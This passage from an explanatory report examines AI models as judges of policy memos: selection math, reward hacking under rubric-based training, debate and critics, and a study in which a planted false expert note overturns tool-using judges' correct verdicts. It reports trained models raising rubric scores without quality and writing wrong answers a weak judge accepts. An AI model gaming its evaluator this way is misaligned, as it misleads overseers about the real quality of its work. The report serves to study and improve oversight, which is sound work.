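### Picking the best of many drafts

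Suppose an AI system writes 16 drafts of the congestion-charge memo and the ministry keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that score and quality are jointly normal with correlation *r*, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A draft with a score of *s* then has an expected quality of *r* × *s*. The highest of 16 scores is 1.77 on average, so

expected gain in quality = 1.77 × *r*

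| Correlation between score and quality | Gain in quality | Amount by which the score overrates the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 1.24 |

Choosing the best of several drafts helps even with a weak judge, but much of the effort spent producing the drafts is wasted. Choosing from three drafts with a perfect judge would give a gain of 0.85, nearly as much as choosing from 16 with a judge that has a correlation of 0.5.

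Picking the highest-scoring draft also magnifies the judge's errors. The judge overrates a random draft about as often as it underrates one, but the winner has usually won partly because the judge overrated it. If scores average 74 with a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation with true quality is 0.5, the winner of 16 drafts will score about 92 but deserve about 83. With 1,000 drafts, the gap would grow from about 9 points to 16. If the judge's errors come partly from a preference for length, the winner will also tend to be long.

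Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, using research reports of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the best of four reports 81 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, but put all four in the right order only 31 percent of the time. The test included only 33 sets of four. The order treated as correct came from other models' scores, and human reviewers removed only the cases where they completely disagreed. The 81 percent therefore partly measures how well models agree with one another.

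### Why training is harsher than selection

Training changes the model that writes the drafts, while selection only chooses among drafts the model would have produced anyway. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several drafts, the judge scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make it more likely to write drafts like the high-scoring ones, repeating this process hundreds of times.

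*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, much like the earlier formula for repeated runs. Noise mostly averages out over many drafts. A constant bias, such as severity, also does little harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that it shifts a judge's scores by a fixed amount, so it can't make them rise during training while a better judge's scores fall. Biases that depend on the text are dangerous because the writer can raise its score by increasing the bias instead of the quality. Reward hacking is when bias raises the score while quality stays the same or falls.

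Raising the bias in a judge's score is often easier than improving the analysis. Suppose a rubric gives one point for estimating what a congestion charge would cost low-income drivers and one point for mentioning air quality. The estimate takes careful analysis, but a writer can earn the other point with a few words. A writer that can't reliably produce the estimate can still learn to mention every topic in the rubric.

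The formula for the best of 16 drafts therefore doesn't apply to training. A judge's scores may correlate at 0.5 with quality on ordinary drafts but much less on drafts by a model trained to raise those scores.

### What happened when researchers trained writers on rubric scores

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging experiment. The researchers trained a model to write research plans, which, like policy memos, propose a course of action under constraints. A copy of the original model graded each plan against ten criteria drawn from a published paper, and the model being trained couldn't see those criteria. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the original and trained models, and preferred the trained model's for 70 percent of the research goals.

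Goel and colleagues used two safeguards that may have helped. They set a strict length limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. They also gave credit for a criterion only if that part of the plan met seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found much worse results with medical and science questions. At regular intervals, they used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of these criteria on medical questions early in training and 65 percent by the end. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

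The stronger judge did not solve the problem, though. When the panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 percent of the questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

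Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are a likely cause. About 90 percent of the points rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A memo rubric that gives points for each option, source and objection would have the same imbalance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical advice. Training raised a small model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric it was trained on, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote four times as much, and in one answer the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters. Cutting the answers by 42 percent did not restore the score, so length was not the whole problem.

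The researchers also had two other models compare the answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each one preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Training on rubrics apparently improved the writing and probably the dialogue. In science, training almost always helped according to one judge model and usually hurt according to the other. A second judge model is therefore not a neutral check, and only people who know the subject could settle the disagreement.

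Training can also go wrong because the judge prefers machine writing from the start. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed sections from good computer science papers and had models rewrite them at about the original length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 preferred the models' sections to the published ones in 64 to 85 percent of comparisons. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped design, the models' sections won every time. Early rubrics listed the paper's content, so they favored sections that tried to summarize the whole paper.

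Li and colleagues then had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the published sections scored higher. The new rubrics rewarded choosing what matters and leaving out the rest, which a good memo also needs to do. In a blind test on their own papers, the researchers preferred a model trained with these rubrics to the untrained one by 16 to 2. The test was small and run by the people who designed the method, which assumes that the published sections were better to begin with. Training on rubrics made in the same way raised the model's score for continuing stories from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human text scores 10. For sections of Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0. The model had to write these from just a title and a section heading, and better rubrics can't supply facts that it lacks.

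Some gains from training are real but small. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding an expert-guided rubric to the reward raised scores by only about one point out of 100 with two outside judges that didn't use the rubric.

### Critiques and debate

Another model can help a judge by writing a critique of the text before the judge evaluates it. The critique might include the fact that the congestion-charge memo leaves out differences in bus service between the two cities.

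*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming and logic problems, with a stronger model proposing an answer and a weaker one judging it. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticisms instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a ministry could probably get most of the benefit from one independent critique. The benefit might be smaller for policy memos, because a judge can work through a counterexample to a program more easily than it can check a claim that drivers will switch to buses.

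Critics can also make training safer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on math problems with a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6 percent. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers brought accuracy to 77.3 percent.

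But the critic's objective was also to win. In early experiments its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. A serious objection to a traffic forecast may not fit in that space.

In a full debate, two models argue for opposite answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the right answer 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either side, did not help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

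The human result is promising, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The questions also had correct answers, which some policy questions don't. A debate might help a mayor decide whether a charge caused a fall in traffic, but it couldn't prove how much weight the mayor should give to fairness.

Critiques also affect the people who read them. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence while influencing which issues human supervisors notice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger one-sided advisers, which made the judges less accurate. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for reviewing documents, requires people to finish their own evaluation before they see the model's, and a ministry could adopt the same rule.

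### Splitting a report into checkable claims

A judge can also check a long report one claim at a time, but adding up the verdicts can hide a fatal error, as it did with the model-written judgments in the Polish exam. The memo's revenue estimate depends on four claims: the number of cars, the fall in traffic, the price and the number of working days. If only the traffic forecast is wrong, the revenue estimate is wrong too, but a program that gives one point for each correct claim still scores it at 75 percent.

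*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the closest test. The researchers grouped the medical criteria without rewording them and gave an answer credit only if it met every criterion in a group. This recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Scoring the whole list at once recovered almost 40 percent. Their full method also denied credit for a group if the answer had a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

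For a memo, the program could group the claims that each conclusion depends on. Grouping makes the judge's accuracy on each claim more important. If a recommendation depends on ten claims and the judge assesses each one correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, it will assess all ten correctly only about 60 percent of the time. An official should therefore read the claims that caused a group to fail before rejecting the memo.

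### Panels of different models

Suppose the ministry again chooses from 16 drafts but averages the scores of three judges, each of which correlates at 0.5 with quality. If the judges' errors are independent, the average correlates at 0.71 with quality, and the expected gain rises from 0.88 to 1.25 standard deviations. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the gain rises only to 1.02.

Panels of models have added little accuracy in some tests. Carro and colleagues tested groups of three to seven judges and found that weighted voting after a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no method of combining judges significantly improved the accuracy of language models. When copies of similar models discussed their answers, a minority that started out right switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority that started out wrong. The pattern reversed in groups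 of different models, so a ministry that uses a panel should choose models from different developers and collect their scores before any discussion.

A panel of models can't correct a fault in its instructions. The three models in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel came from different developers, but when given the rubric, they preferred answers that they rated worse without it.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

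*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges are harder to mislead when they can use tools to search the web, open files and run calculations. Four judges checked whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database or verifying claims on the web. The researchers then repeated the test with a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

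The note overturned up to 40 percent of the judges' previously correct verdicts. It affected every judge on every set of tasks. Even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work changed about a tenth of the correct verdicts.

The two Claude judges changed their verdicts more often, not less, in runs where they took more steps to investigate. In 67 to 75 percent of the cases where they changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, they had found the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, but deferred to the expert anyway. A warning not to rely on earlier reviews reduced the share of correct verdicts that one judge changed to wrong ones from 18 to 5 percent. But it also reduced the share of mistakes that the judge corrected after seeing the expert's note, from 30 to 12 percent.

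Most of these tasks had results that a program could check. A policy memo might be more vulnerable, because a judge can't confirm a traffic forecast by opening a file. If the cover page includes a claim that the chief economist has approved the forecast, the ministry should remove it before the judge reads the memo. Once the judge has given a verdict, the ministry can show it any earlier review and ask for specific evidence before accepting a change.

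### Auditing the judge

Whichever aids it uses, the ministry still needs people to check a sample of memos. Suppose AI systems write 3,000 memos and a judge passes 80 percent of them. An audit by experts shows that the judge passes 95 percent of good memos and 50 percent of bad ones. The same kind of correction as for citation precision gives *g*, the share of memos that are good:

0.80 = 0.95*g* + 0.50(1 − *g*)

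*g* = (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) ≈ 0.67

So only about 67 percent of the memos are good.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good memos** | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| **Bad memos** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |

A small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty because the 95 and 50 percent rates are estimates. Suppose the experts graded 100 memos from an earlier batch, and the judge passed 57 of the 60 good ones and 20 of the 40 bad ones. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 53 to 83 percent for the share of good memos. An audit four times as large with the same rates would narrow the interval to 59 to 75 percent.

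With a judge this weak, the ministry would do better to have the experts grade 100 of the new memos chosen at random. If they found 67 good ones, the interval would be 58 to 76 percent without using the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a way to combine the experts' grades with the judge's, but in this example it would reduce the margin of error only from about 9 points to 8.

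The correction becomes unstable when a judge barely distinguishes good memos from bad. If the judge passed 60 percent of good memos and 50 percent of bad ones, a one-point error in the overall pass rate would change the corrected estimate by ten points. The correction can also fail completely. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions reported no defects where human reviewers confirmed 23, so no formula could recover the true rate from its verdicts.

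The error rates from an audit also apply only to texts similar to those audited. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of review comments using 164 pairs that people had checked. None of those 164 compared two human comments, so the researchers had to assume the model's error rates were the same for such pairs. Training a writer against the judge makes this problem worse. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weak judge never changed, but its verdicts became less trustworthy as the writer adapted to it. A ministry should therefore repeat the audit on memos by the trained writer.

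### What each use demands of a judge

| Use | What the judge must do | What limits the harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking AI systems | Favor the better system on average | Errors on single memos tend to cancel |
| Giving feedback | Identify real faults and explain them | The writer can reject bad advice |
| Flagging drafts for review | Catch most bad drafts | An official reads the flagged drafts, but not the others |
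| Rewarding training | Stay accurate as the writer adapts | Separate checks by people during training |
| Approving advice unread | Catch nearly every serious fault | Nothing until someone acts on the advice |

Ranking AI systems requires the least from a judge, provided the judge doesn't consistently prefer one system's style. *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a statistical model that can compare systems while also estimating such preferences and the differences between human and model graders.

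Feedback is also fairly safe if the writer knows the subject. Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using models to judge legal answers for feedback and benchmarks, and to assist examiners but not replace them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a major AI conference. Researchers who received AI reviews valued thorough comments that they could act on, but complained of nitpicking and misreadings. Some worried that authors would start writing to suit the AI, which would be a human version of reward hacking.

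Flagging can save a lot of reading even with a weak judge. If officials read only the 600 memos that the judge failed in the example, they would find 500 bad ones, compared with about 200 in a random 600. But the judge would pass another 500 bad memos. Officials should also read a random sample of the memos that pass to estimate how many bad ones they are missing.

A judge used for training needs to be accurate on texts that nobody has written yet, so auditing it beforehand is not enough. The ministry would have to ask experts at intervals to compare new drafts with the untrained model's, and stop training if they began to prefer the untrained model's drafts, even if the judge's scores were still rising.

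The most demanding use of a model judge is approving advice that no person reads. In the example, 500 of the 2,400 approved memos, or 21 percent, are bad. To reduce that to 1 percent, the judge would have to pass only about 2 percent of bad memos instead of 50 percent. Even if it rejected all 150 bad memos in an audit, the true share of bad memos it passes could still be as high as 2 percent. With a third of memos bad, experts would have to grade about 450 memos to find those 150, and they would have to repeat the audit whenever the judge or the writer changed.
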